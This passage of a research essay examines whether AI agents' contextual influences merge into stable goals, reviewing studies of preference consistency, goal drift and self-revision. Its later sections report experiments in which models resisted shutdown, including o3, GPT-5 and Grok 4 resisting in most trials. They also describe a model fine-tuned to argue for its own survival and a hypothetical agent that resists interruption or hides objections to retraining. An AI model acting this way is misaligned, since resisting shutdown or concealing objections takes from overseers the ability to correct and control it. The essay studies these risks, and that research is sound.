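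The results of the fine-tuning experiments are consistent with both directions. But training caused the changes in these experiments, so they are little evidence about what a model would decide if it deliberately revised its values.

### What inconsistency costs

Going with the stronger pull works badly when choices made in different contexts need to be coordinated. Suppose the diamond agent works near a mine in the morning and trades ten minutes of looking at its collection for 20 diamonds. In the afternoon, beside its collection, it refuses to trade ten minutes of looking for 200 diamonds. If it had refused the first trade and accepted the second, it would have spent just as long looking at its collection and gained 180 more diamonds.

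Coherence arguments generalise this kind of loss. A strategy is dominated if another available strategy is better in at least one respect the agent cares about and worse in none. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, sets out the argument many writers on AI risk have relied on.

1. An agent that cannot be represented as maximising expected utility is liable to follow dominated strategies.
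2. Sufficiently advanced agents will not follow dominated strategies.
3. Therefore sufficiently advanced agents can be represented as maximising expected utility.

Many of these writers present the first premise as a proven theorem. Thornley checked the theorems they cite and found that none states it. The best known, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, is that an agent can be represented in this way if and only if its preferences satisfy four conditions, and it does not involve dominated strategies. Another theorem does involve them, but it assumes two of the four conditions. *Let's look for coherence theorems* later made the premise more precise and proved that it is false in general.

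The most important condition here is completeness, which requires that for any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. An agent could instead have what Thornley calls a preferential gap. For example, someone may have no preference between a Fabergé egg and their long-lost wedding album. If they were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make them choose it. If they still have no preference with the dollar added, they have a gap.

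An agent with several contextual influences might easily have gaps in its preferences. If it prefers one option to another only when all the relevant influences agree, it will have no preference when they disagree, because nothing has set how much each influence counts relative to the others.

The usual argument against gaps is a "money pump", a series of trades that leaves the agent worse off. Suppose the person has the egg and a dollar. They have no preference between this and the album, so they may trade both for the album. They also have no preference between the album and the egg alone, so they may then trade the album for the egg, losing a dollar they could have kept.

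They don't have to make both swaps. Thornley points out that they can avoid the loss by never choosing an option worse than one they have already turned down. Once they have given up the egg with the dollar, they keep the album. This policy never requires them to act against a preference if their preferences are transitive, they know which trades are coming and they can predict their own later choices. An agent that doesn't know what is coming may still lose money, but so may an agent with complete preferences.

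### Does avoiding waste create a single goal?

John Wentworth and David Lorell have argued that agents with incomplete preferences follow dominated strategies. Petersen (2023) disputes this in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*. His agent considers whole plans and picks any acceptable one that is not worse than another plan that was available earlier. He proves that if the agent works backward from the possible endings, it avoids dominated plans even when it is uncertain what will happen.

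The agent might fill in the gaps in its preferences over time, so that after enough choices it acted exactly like an agent with complete preferences. Petersen argues that this does not happen when the agent can foresee the choices it may face. He compares the agent to a mule that cannot rank a bale of hay against a bucket of water. Once the mule starts walking toward the hay, an observer can predict where it will end up, but its first step was arbitrary. For agents that meet choices they had never considered, he proves that some gaps always remain, and that none close if no new options appear.

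A commenter replied that the rule just moves all the filling in to the first moment, when the agent picks its plan. An example shows why this is partly right. Suppose the diamond agent will face one of two offers, with equal probability. The first gives it 10 diamonds in exchange for one minute of looking, and the second gives it 10 minutes of looking in exchange for one diamond. If either influence can block a trade when it comes up, the agent will refuse whichever offer comes. If both influences support a plan, made in advance, to accept whichever offer comes, the agent can expect to gain 4.5 diamonds and 4.5 minutes of looking.

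| Plan | Expected change in diamonds | Expected change in minutes looking |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse both offers | 0 | 0 |
| Accept both | +4.5 | +4.5 |
| Accept only the first | +5 | −0.5 |
| Accept only the second | −0.5 | +5 |

Petersen's rule excludes refusing both offers, which is worse by both measures than accepting both, and permits the other three plans. An observer could describe the agent as having a fixed exchange rate whichever of the three it picks. For example, if it accepts only the first offer, it behaves as though ten minutes of looking were worth less than one diamond. But the agent could just as well have picked another permitted plan, and its choice doesn't set a rate for offers the plan doesn't cover.

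To avoid waste, then, an agent must coordinate the choices it can foresee, but it doesn't need a single goal that ranks everything. There may be other reasons to expect one. Some people who accept the proofs think an equally capable agent with complete preferences would usually be simpler to build, because it needs no extra rule to protect it from waste. If training favours simplicity, it might produce that agent first. This is close to Ngo's argument and has the same weakness, since nobody has shown how much simpler such an agent would be inside a real network.

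Like Omohundro's argument about self-repair, the mine example assumes an agent that already has lasting concerns. If the morning influence favors only outcomes before noon, gaining ten minutes of looking in the afternoon does not make up for losing ten in the morning.

### Where the pressure stops

Even if inconsistency is harmful, something has to detect the harm and correct it. Training can do this by rewarding consistent behaviour. Turner and Pope expected training to discourage a baby from turning toward the juice, then toward a friendly adult, and then back again without reaching either. This kind of switching wastes time in nearly every task.

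However, training can correct behavior only in the situations it covers. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* ends by noting that selection acts on a limited range of situations, mainly those in which developers train, test and use the AI. Competition may force developers to build AIs that behave coherently in those situations, but it does not require coherence everywhere, which the most worrying stories about AI takeover assume. A model might trade speed against accuracy at a consistent rate across thousands of programming tasks and still have no stable goals for what it would do if it controlled a country.

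Reflection has no such limit, because an agent can think about situations it has never met. In May 2026, Mallen wrote that the behavioral selection model leaves out reflection and deliberation, which might turn out to be the main cause of AI motivations. Mallen also expected motivations to evolve while AIs are in use, through memory and communication between copies, much as culture has shaped what people want. But Mallen thought AIs were not yet stable enough for this, because their errors tended to accumulate when they worked on very long texts.

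For reflection to produce stable goals, its conclusions also have to last. Turner's AI can read and rewrite its own weights, run experiments on copies and return to an earlier version. A language model with frozen weights may reason its way to a sensible compromise among its values, but the compromise ends with the conversation unless something preserves it. The model could write it in a memory file to read in later conversations, or developers could train the model on the conversation. In the first case, the compromise is itself a contextual influence, triggered by the file, and wouldn't change how copies behave if they never read it.

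### One goal, a coalition or neither

These arguments point to three outcomes. In the first, one goal absorbs or displaces the rest, as when a utilitarian comes to value honesty only for its results. In the second, a stable coalition, several motivations persist and the agent trades them off the same way in every context. Turner's diamond AI is an example, although he describes the result as a utility function. In the third, lasting inconsistency, the agent's trade-offs continue to change with the context.

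Suppose an agent began with influences toward diamonds and chess. The table shows how it might behave after each outcome, assuming that diamonds become its only goal in the first.

| Test | One goal | Stable coalition | Lasting inconsistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone offers it 50 diamonds to skip an evening of chess, once at the mine and once at the chessboard | Accepts both times | Gives the same answer both times | May accept at the mine and refuse at the board |
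| It learns that chess will never again help it get diamonds | Stops playing | Still plays | Still plays when it sees a board |
| Developers offer to remove its interest in chess so that it will produce more diamonds | Accepts | Weighs the lost chess against the extra diamonds | Gives an answer that depends on where they ask |

The second test, a form of outcome devaluation, distinguishes an agent that plays chess for diamonds from one that also cares about chess. The first test works only if the circumstances are otherwise the same. An agent may have a good reason to refuse at the board, such as an opponent who is already waiting, and a stable coalition would take that into account.

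The boundaries between these outcomes are also blurred. A coalition that gives diamonds a weight of 0.99 would be hard to distinguish from a single goal. An agent might be consistent about the things it often thinks about and inconsistent about the rest. This seems the most likely result if the agent reflects only occasionally, because it would fix the conflicts it noticed and leave the others.

People are the main evidence that an intelligent agent can remain inconsistent for a long time. Some alternate for years between heavy drinking and avoiding bars, although they can foresee the whole cycle and would prefer to end it. But people cannot edit their brains or restore earlier versions of themselves. An AI that could do both would be much better able to keep a bargain between its competing influences, and the influences active when it first used these abilities would have an unusually large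 effect on what it became.

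## Do language models' preferences grow more consistent as the models improve?

Nobody has yet observed an AI modify itself to have a single goal or a stable coalition of influences, but researchers can ask language models of different abilities to choose between outcomes and check whether their choices are consistent. If capable agents tend to resolve their inner conflicts, better models should contradict themselves less, and a preference measured in one setting should predict what the model does in another.

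### Fitting a utility function to choices

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) found that more capable language models have more consistent preferences. They tested 23 models, ranging from small open ones to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The models had to choose between pairs of outcomes by answering "A" or "B". The outcomes came from a list of 500, which included receiving a kayak and a 10 per cent fall in global poverty.

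The researchers then looked for utilities that would reproduce the choices. Models don't always give the same answer, so the method treats the utility of each outcome as a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The probability of choosing x over y is then:

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ)/√(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. The table gives invented choice rates for three outcomes, assuming that σ is the same for each and that the square root equals 1.

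| Comparison | How often the model chooses the first | Implied gap in utility |
|---|---|---|
| Poverty falls, or scientists discover a new species | 84% | 1.0 |
| Scientists discover a new species, or the model receives a kayak | 69% | 0.5 |
| Poverty falls, or the model receives a kayak | 93% | 1.5 |

Utilities of 1.5, 0.5 and 0 fit all three rates. The last row tests whether the preferences are consistent, because the first two gaps add up to 1.5 and so determine what the third should be. If the model had chosen the kayak over lower poverty 70 per cent of the time, its preferences would have formed a cycle that no three utilities could fit.

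A list of 500 outcomes contains 124,750 pairs, and the method uses only two numbers per outcome to explain the choices between them, so a good fit is unlikely to be an accident. The fitted utilities predicted new choices more accurately for larger models. In the largest, fewer than 1 per cent of triples formed a cycle (preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A), compared with the 25 per cent expected from random choices. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average utility of its possible results. When the models answered open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

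For questions of this kind, the results are evidence against the idea that models' preferences will stay inconsistent as the models improve. They do not show whether a model has one goal or several influences in a stable balance, because an agent that values both diamonds and chess, and always trades one for the other at the same rate, also has a utility function.

### Ties and gaps

Some models answered "A" whichever outcome was listed first. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as expressing indifference. They asked each question in both orders and averaged the answers, so a model that always answered "A" was counted as choosing each outcome 50 per cent of the time. The utilities then fitted much better.

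But an even split could also come from a preferential gap, like the one between the Fabergé egg and the wedding album. A good fit does not prove that a model can rank everything, because the method can hide such a gap by giving one outcome a very large σ. For example, a model might always take the egg and a dollar over the egg alone, but pick at random between either of these and the album. If the means are 0 for the egg, 2 for the egg and dollar, and 1 for the album, with a σ of 0.5 for the first two and 10 for the album, the formula gives 99.8 per cent for the first choice and between 46 and 54 per cent for the others.

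In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models, from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and made each model start on the task it chose. In one experiment, the models picked which of two questions to answer and then answered it. More capable models had fewer cycles, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, with a correlation of −0.67 between capability and cycles. The researchers also counted a habit of picking the option in the same position as inconsistency.

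Part of this trend comes from weak models that favour one position. Without the six most biased models, the correlation was −0.60, and the rank correlation weakened to −0.43, which could be due to chance. In a similar experiment with professional tasks, excluding the biased models weakened the correlation to −0.25.

The models' preferences look more like a collection of separate influences than a single goal, because no obvious aim connects them. The models tended to avoid long, tedious tasks, questions where the user wouldn't welcome an honest answer, and work from the real-estate industry. They preferred explaining concepts and answering questions that invited abstract reflection.

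### The same preference in another format

A utility function that fits answers well in one question format does not show that the preferences hold in other contexts. The diamond agent described earlier values looking at its collection little when at the mine and highly when beside the collection. A researcher who asked every question at the mine could find no cycles in its preferences and fit a utility function perfectly. Another researcher could do the same beside the collection, and the inconsistency would appear only when they compared their results.

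Mazeika and colleagues varied their questions by translating them into other languages, adding typing errors, relabelling the options and placing the questions after long software logs. These changes had little effect on how GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini ranked the outcomes. But every version forced the model to pick one of two outcomes.

The earlier study, which required GPT-4o to favour one option, had found that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) asked GPT-4o to compare lives in 11 countries on two scales. On a four-point scale, which again required it to favour one country, it valued the lives unequally. On a five-point scale with "no preference" in the middle, it chose "no preference" every time.

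Training may have taught GPT-4o to state that all lives are equal, so that its underlying preference appears only when it is forced to choose. Or the forced choice may turn a slight tendency, too weak to matter anywhere else, into a ranking. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations, but the ranking from forced choices did not predict the answers in the other format.

Khan and colleagues found similar shifts in Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large. Reversing the order of the answers to survey questions, or asking for a number instead of words, often changed a model's opinions by more than the typical difference between countries. The models also rated job applicants' cover letters differently when required to give reasons. These results suggest that inconsistency persists as models improve, at least for weakly held opinions.

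Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, tried to separate weak preferences from strong ones. They tested 24 models, including versions of Llama, Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Claude. Each model compared 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, in the abstract, and then chose what to do in 3,000 imagined dilemmas where the values conflicted. The researchers ranked the values by each method and correlated the two rankings. They also checked whether the rankings matched more closely in more capable models, using the 16 models for which they had capability scores.

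| Where the model could give a neutral answer | Match between the two rankings | Correlation of the match with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | Varied widely; about 0.2 for Llama-3.1-405B | −0.20 |
| Abstract comparisons only | Higher; about 0.7 for Llama-3.1-405B | 0.58 |
| Both | Near zero or negative for many models | −0.04 |

Allowing neutral answers in the abstract comparisons filtered out weak preferences, and the strong ones predicted choices in the dilemmas fairly well. When models could also stay neutral in the dilemmas, many did so too often for the researchers to build a useful ranking. This suggests that models have a few priorities that hold across both formats and many that do not. The few that hold seem to become more consistent as models become more capable, but only one of the three methods shows this.

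Some evidence suggests that the best recent models' choices depend less on the format of the question. *DelegationBench* (2026) tested ten models on the same 48 questions about when an AI agent should act without checking first, in five equivalent formats. Changing the format altered how often Claude Opus 4.8 chose to act by at most 4.2 percentage points, compared with 52.5 for the small open model GPT-OSS-20B. Models that gave the same answer when asked again also changed less across formats. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) reports a similar pattern within the Llama 3 and Qwen2 families, where larger models were typically more likely to stick to a decision when the prompt named the values at stake.

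### Preferences that don't motivate

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether language models work harder for a prize they strongly prefer to another, as people usually do. They used seven models: DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini, GLM-5.1, Kimi K2.5, MiMo V2.5 Pro, Qwen3.5 9B and Qwen3.6 Plus. They first fitted utilities to each model's forced choices, and the utilities predicted 94.4 per cent of new choices.

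Next, the models wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition. Each model was told that if its entry won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, which was either high or low in the model's ranking. Judges who did not know about this promise preferred the entry written for the high-ranked outcome 51.2 per cent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable effect.

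The models could have written better, since judges preferred the result 76.8 per cent of the time when the prompt urged them to make an effort. Some promises also affected their writing. When winning would fund something harmful, judges preferred the models' entry over one written with no sponsor only 40.5 per cent of the time. However, developers train models to be cautious around harmful text, so such text might have this effect even if the model doesn't consider the consequences.

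These results favour lasting inconsistency more clearly than changes in survey answers do. The models reliably tended toward certain outcomes when they had to choose, but this tendency had no measurable effect when they could have worked for the same outcomes. A contextual influence with a narrow trigger would behave this way. A stable coalition could produce the same result if the models did not believe the promise.

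Preferences inferred from practical decisions may be more useful. Yamin, Tang and colleagues studied medical diagnoses by GPT-5, DeepSeek R1 and Llama-4 Scout in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026). They asked each model how likely a patient was to be ill and, separately, whether to diagnose the illness, rule it out or defer. If a model cannot defer and diagnoses an illness whenever it puts the probability above 20 per cent, it acts as though missing the illness were four times as bad as a false alarm.

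The models' decisions were substantially but imperfectly consistent with such trade-offs. All the models struggled to describe the trade-off they were making and to adopt a different one on request. The consistency fits a stable coalition of influences within one kind of medical decision, but it does not show that a model would weigh false alarms the same way when looking for software faults.

### Systematic and inconsistent errors

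*The Hot Mess of AI* approaches the question through mistakes. An agent that steadily pursues the wrong goal should go wrong in the same way each time, whereas an agent without a stable goal may go wrong differently on each attempt. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, therefore split a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around their average. If the right answer is 10, a model that always says 12 has a squared bias of 4 and no variance. A model that says 8 half the time and 12 half the time has no bias and a variance of 4. Both have the same error, but it is all systematic in the first model and all due to inconsistency in the second. For multiple-choice questions, the researchers used a version of the formula that works with probabilities.

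The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion weights, all much weaker than today's best. The tasks included science questions, programming and questions about AI safety. The share of the models' error that came from inconsistency grew as they reasoned or acted for longer. Harder questions take more reasoning, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. Attempts with longer reasoning were still more inconsistent, though about equally accurate.

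Larger Qwen3 models had a smaller inconsistent share of error (the part due to variance) on easy general-knowledge questions. On the hardest questions, the share stayed the same or rose with model size, although that trend was noisy. The share can rise even as a model becomes less erratic, if bias shrinks faster than variance. For example, if squared bias falls from 6 to 1 and variance from 4 to 3, the total error drops from 10 to 4, but the inconsistent share rises from 40 to 75 per cent.

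Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. This suggests that inconsistency may persist as models improve, but it is weak evidence about goals, since a chess player can blunder unpredictably and still want to win. The tasks also had clear targets, and the researchers expect systematic error to dominate where developers reward the wrong thing.

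Scatter is also different from dependence on context. The diamond agent could always give one answer at the mine and the opposite answer beside its collection. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) separates the two by asking 20 factual questions in three ways, 20 times each. The leading models it covers kept to one position on at least 17 of the questions, while models fine-tuned on insecure code or reward hacking did so on none. Most of the variation appeared across repeats of the same wording, so it was mainly scatter. Some of the strange behaviour of narrowly trained models may therefore be noise, with no particular trigger. These questions were factual, though, and a model could be consistent about facts but not preferences, or the reverse.

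### Goals over long runs

An agent may also start with one goal and gradually act on another, which researchers call goal drift. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025), every agent tended to drift more when a task required it to adapt over a long period and other messages pushed against its goal. One likely cause was that agents increasingly copied patterns in their own history as it grew.

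Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the test with newer models. Each model managed an imaginary investment fund with instructions to maximise profit, while receiving news and messages that urged it to reduce emissions instead. If the agent has invested its whole budget, the drift score is the share of that budget in the wrong stocks. GPT-4o-mini drifted over the course of 30 steps, but GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.1, Qwen3-235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 hardly drifted.

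The newer models then took over from GPT-4o-mini after it had drifted. Their instructions were the same, but the history now contained 30 steps of GPT-4o-mini's poor choices. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift. The versions of Gemini and Claude that reason before acting usually recognised the right goal but did not fully return to it. Only the two GPT-5 models consistently recovered, and only GPT-5.1 did so in a harder version with a planned change of goal.

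In another experiment, each model pursued profit for 15 steps before the researchers rewrote its instructions to favour low emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept pursuing profit. The GPT and Gemini models and the reasoning version of Claude switched to the new goal.

For most of these models, a record of past actions seems to act as a trigger that competes with the instructions, which supports the view that inconsistency will last. GPT-5.1 is closer to having one stable priority, at least in this simulation. However, some of the apparent drift was confusion about the task. GPT-5-mini recovered fully only when the instructions stated that it had to use the whole budget, including money already in stocks. The experiments also measure how well an agent keeps to a goal that someone else supplied, which it could easily drop while keeping its own.

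### Models that rewrite their own instructions

The arguments for consolidation rely on reflection, which none of these experiments tests directly. *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (Stroganov, 2026) came closer by letting models revise their own system prompt, the standing instructions a model reads before each conversation. A model started with an empty prompt, wrote a new version, tried it in conversations, and then either adopted it or declared that it was finished. There were 54 runs with six models: Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Grok-4 and Gemini-3 Pro. In some runs the model was free to do as it liked, and in others it had to make itself happier or better.

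Both Claude models finished in every run, and Opus usually did so within three rounds. GPT-4o finished in only 11 per cent of its runs. The researcher let one run continue for 101 rounds, in which GPT-4o mostly swapped one set of grand adjectives for another and described each change as a major advance. Whether Grok-4 and GPT-5.1 finished depended on the task. Grok-4 always finished when it was free or seeking happiness and never when it was trying to improve. GPT-5.1 always finished when it was free and never when it was seeking happiness.

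Honesty, clarity and curiosity recurred in all six models' prompts and remained through the longest run. No model reduced its values to a single one, so the content of the prompts supports the idea that values form a stable coalition. Grok-4's and GPT-5.1's satisfaction with the result depended on context. But the experiment measured what the models wrote about themselves, and praising honesty in a prompt may do little to make a model honest. The models had also already been trained as assistants, so they may have been describing the character their developers gave them.

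Other evidence suggests that such descriptions are poor guides to behaviour. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), models' direct predictions of their own behaviour correlated at only 0.04 with what they did. The correlation rose to 0.22 when models were asked which of two situations was more likely to bring out a behaviour, but even those answers seemed to reflect general knowledge of AI assistants. The models also understated how often they would behave harmfully. Turner's story about diamonds requires an agent that can predict which of its influences a situation will activate. A model that predicts its own behaviour this poorly could write a sensible compromise among its values and still leave out the influences that cause most of its problems.

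## What follows for self-preservation, resource-seeking and other convergent drives?

The classical argument for convergent drives assumes an agent with a lasting goal, such as a robot that disables its off switch so it can play more chess. If training instead produces contextual influences that never merge, some of the argument's premises fail, though others still hold while an influence is active.

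### The argument, premise by premise

The argument for convergent drives starts with a goal about outcomes some way into the future. A contextual influence can favour such outcomes, but whether it supports these drives depends on how far ahead the outcomes lie. Suppose an agent has T minutes to work on a program. There is a 10 per cent chance that someone will stop it at the start, and preventing this would take five minutes. The agent can expect 0.9T minutes of work if it does nothing and T − 5 minutes if it prevents the interruption, so prevention is better only when T is more than 50. An influence that favours progress over the next two hours would therefore push for preventing the interruption, while one that favours progress over the next 20 minutes would push against it.

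In a June 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, said developers might train agents on tasks lasting a week or a month at most. By default, he would expect such an agent to learn to get a high score within that time, which would give it much less reason to take over the world than a longer-term goal would. He considered it plausible that deception learned on short tasks would carry over to long ones, but only because no argument rules it out.

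The second premise, that the agent predicts the effects of its actions and chooses accordingly, holds for influences that use planning but not for reflexes. A reflex to type the next command might keep an agent working after an operator tells it to stop, but it would not lead the agent to prepare for the next interruption.

The third premise combines the claims that an agent benefits from continuing to exist, from gaining resources and from keeping its present goal. For a contextual influence, the first two claims often hold until the task is over, but the third often fails. If an agent will finish repairing a program in ten minutes, whether it still cares about the program tomorrow makes no difference to the program. The exception is an influence that favours outcomes outside the context that triggers it. If it favours the program working next year, then while it is active it also favours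 plans that keep the agent interested in the program.

Even where power is useful, knowing this may not help much in predicting what an agent will do. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), Christian Tarsney defends what he considers the true core of the argument, but warns that in many situations the agent's options can't be ranked by any relevant notion of power. For instance, two jobs might offer an agent different tools and contacts without either giving it more power overall.

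Finally, the agent must recognise the benefit and have no competing motive that outweighs it. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, points out that staying on can serve one of an agent's goals without serving its goals as a whole, because the agent may also value respecting people's wishes. If contextual influences drive an agent's decisions, its competing motives change with the context, so it might resist shutdown in one conversation and accept it in another, even if staying on would be equally useful in both.

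### Three routes to a convergent drive

An active influence can lead to self-preservation or resource-seeking most directly by prompting the agent to plan. An agent repairing a program may plan to request more memory, use an idle server or delay an interruption, because each makes success more likely. These subgoals are temporary and don't require a general preference for servers or for staying on. The reason for them disappears when the agent finishes the repair or the influence's trigger goes away.

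The results of pursuing a subgoal can outlast the subgoal, though. An agent that gained control of a server on Monday may still have it on Friday, when a different influence could lead the agent to use it. Written notes can also revive a subgoal.

Steps that help with many tasks can also become influences of their own. In Turner's story about diamonds, seeking power was useful so often in training that the AI acquired a separate power-seeking shard. This learned drive was active in most situations, especially when the AI could gain options or improve its chances of survival, and the AI no longer had to work out each time that power would lead to diamonds. The earlier calculation with four training environments suggests how such a drive could form. If every environment contains obstacles, and persisting past them always earns reward, training strengthens a general push to persist more than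 separate responses to each environment.

*How could a machine end up with its own priorities?* (If Anyone Builds It), which accompanies a book on the dangers of advanced AI, argues that hard tasks reward tenacity even when its target is slightly wrong. For example, early humans who were determined to have a sharper axe survived and reproduced better than those who lazed about, even though wanting an axe is not the same as wanting descendants. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a model trained for long tasks often kept trying where earlier models had stopped and returned to the user. This is evidence of persistence but not of a learned drive, because the model may just have been better at pursuing temporary subgoals.

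Bostrom disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an urge, and a learned drive is an urge. It could push an agent to gather computer memory it has no use for, much as rats with long training kept pressing a lever for food they no longer wanted. A reflex to gather resources would not lead the agent to stop developers from removing that reflex. A drive that used the agent's planning might lead it to resist, if the planning looked far enough ahead, because the agent would gather less without the drive. In Turner's story, the other shards oppose the power-seeking shard because its growth would reduce their influence.

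Besides reward, fine-tuning on example answers can produce such a drive. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes a model fine-tuned on answers that treated its continued operation as worth preserving. The tendency then appeared in various situations involving shutdown, replacement and migration. In one, the model acted as a university help desk during an account migration. The user repeatedly asked for a short incident note, but the model recommended keeping itself available, citing what it had learned about users' problems. It argued for its own survival without refusing or deceiving anyone. Because the researchers created the tendency deliberately, the experiment shows that a learned drive can spread but provides little evidence about how often one arises by accident.

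The remaining route to convergent drives is consolidation. If influences merge into a single lasting goal or a stable coalition, the agent has a reason to protect itself in every context, including new ones. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* suggests that one copy might adopt an ambitious long-term goal, by chance or because someone gave it a very ambitious task, and pass the goal to other copies through shared memory. Consolidation would then not have to happen separately in each copy.

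Thorstad's objection still applies after consolidation. A catastrophe would badly set back many goals, so an agent whose coalition of influences gave enough weight to human welfare would have a reason to accept a shutdown that prevented one.

| | Temporary subgoal | Learned drive | Drive from a lasting goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| How long it lasts | Until the task ends or the trigger goes away | Until further training changes it, though it may be inactive for long periods | As long as the goal lasts |
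| How wide it reaches | Whatever would help with the current task | Situations like those in which the step paid off | Every situation in which the step would serve the goal |
| Whether it protects itself | Protects the task, but seldom the influence behind it | Only if it uses planning and looks far enough ahead | Yes, by protecting the goal |

### A coding agent that someone stops

Suppose a coding agent is repairing a billing program for a customer, and three of the program's forty tests still fail when an operator tells the agent to stop. Later, the operator gives the same agent an unrelated job, assigning meeting rooms. The table shows what the agent would be expected to do under each route if no other motive, such as obedience, determines its behavior. The lasting goal in this example is to finish as many programs as possible, now and in the future.

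| Event | Temporary subgoal | Learned drive to keep working | Lasting goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The operator stops the agent while three tests fail | May delay until they pass | May delay | Resists if that would lead to more finished programs in the long run |
| The customer cancels the program before the operator stops the agent | Stops | May carry on | Drops the program, but may still resist shutdown |
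| The operator stops the agent after all the tests pass | Stops | May look for more to do | May resist, because other programs need work |
| While assigning rooms, the agent could secretly return to the program | Leaves it alone, unless something revives the influence | Leaves it alone and keeps assigning rooms | Returns to it if the benefit is worth the risk |
| While it assigns rooms, developers offer to remove its interest in programs | Does not mind | Probably does not mind | Has a reason to object, or to hide its objection |

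Interrupting the agent while it assigns rooms to meetings would not show whether it has a learned drive to avoid interruption or only a temporary subgoal, because the new task could itself produce such a subgoal until every meeting has a room. A better test is to stop the agent when it has nothing left to do, since only a learned drive or a lasting goal would then lead it to try to stay on.

The first row is also a poor test for a lasting goal. An agent with a lasting goal of finishing programs may stop at once if it expects resistance to lead to retraining, so that it can finish more programs later. It could then look safer than an agent that delays for ten minutes and then forgets about the program.

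### How models respond to shutdown

In the best-known shutdown experiment, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues (2025) gave models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. According to Thorstad, the published study tested thirteen models, and the three most capable, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88 to 95 per cent of trials. A request to comply with shutdown lowered the rate to 2 per cent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. When the instructions gave shutdown priority over everything else, Grok 4 still resisted 2 per cent of the time.

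Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* examined whether the models were trying to survive or were unsure which instruction took priority. The researchers ran a similar experiment on Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 1,000 trials of each version. They counted anything other than immediate compliance as a failure, which was a stricter standard than Schlatter and colleagues used.

| Version | Immediate compliance |
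|---|---|
| The instructions do not mention shutdown in advance | 7% |
| The instructions say that the model must allow a shutdown | 84% |
| The instructions give shutdown priority over the maths and explain how to comply | 100% |
| As above, and a newer model will replace this one after its deletion | 100% |
| The shutdown comes after the model has submitted its answers | 100% |

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied in all 500 trials of each of the last three versions. The last row is the most informative, because its instructions did not give shutdown any special priority. The models stopped resisting once they had finished the work, as they would if resistance had been a temporary subgoal. If the models had a strong drive to survive, the threat of deletion should have activated it, but they complied. However, some of their reasoning suggested that they suspected a test, so they may not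 have believed the threat.

A model can comply in every trial even when something pushes it not to. In the formula for bids, suppose the unfinished work adds 2 to the score for continuing, and an instruction to stop adds 4 to the score for stopping. The model then continues 12 per cent of the time. If a clearer instruction adds 9 instead, the unfinished work still adds 2, but the model continues only about once in 1,100 trials. Researchers who ran 1,000 trials would have a 40 per cent chance of seeing it stop every time.

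A commenter on the Google DeepMind report made this point without giving numbers. He thought the models had noticed that staying on would help them, but cared more about following explicit instructions. One of the researchers replied that there are two kinds of instrumental convergence. In narrow instrumental convergence, a model avoids shutdown because being shut down would interrupt its current task. In general instrumental convergence, training has made the model seek to preserve itself whenever it can. The researcher thought the narrow kind, together with instruction-following, explained all the results. The commenter saw no important difference between the two, because a model only has to think harder to realise that the same reasoning applies to other tasks.

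The researcher's distinction matters if influences are contextual. An agent assigning rooms may understand that staying on would help it repair the billing program, but if nothing prompts it to repair the program, that knowledge gives it no reason to act. The commenter is right, though, that this offers little protection while the agent has a task, since each new task can give it a reason to avoid interruption.

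### Newer models and real programming sessions

More recent evidence comes from a setting similar to the coding example. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted shutdown requests into recordings of agents at work and asked seven models to continue them. Two sets of recordings came from the benchmarks SWE-bench Verified (faults in real software) and Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line tasks). The third, SWE-chat, recorded real programmers working with coding agents. The models could check whether a request came from an authorised operator.

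Across 63,000 tests, the models failed to comply 0.8 per cent of the time on SWE-bench, 3.6 per cent on Terminal-Bench and 1.4 per cent on SWE-chat. The open model Qwen 3.8 27B had the highest rate, 11.7 per cent on Terminal-Bench, while GPT-5.6-Sol and Fable 5 never exceeded 0.3 per cent. Some models continued even after confirming that the request was genuine.

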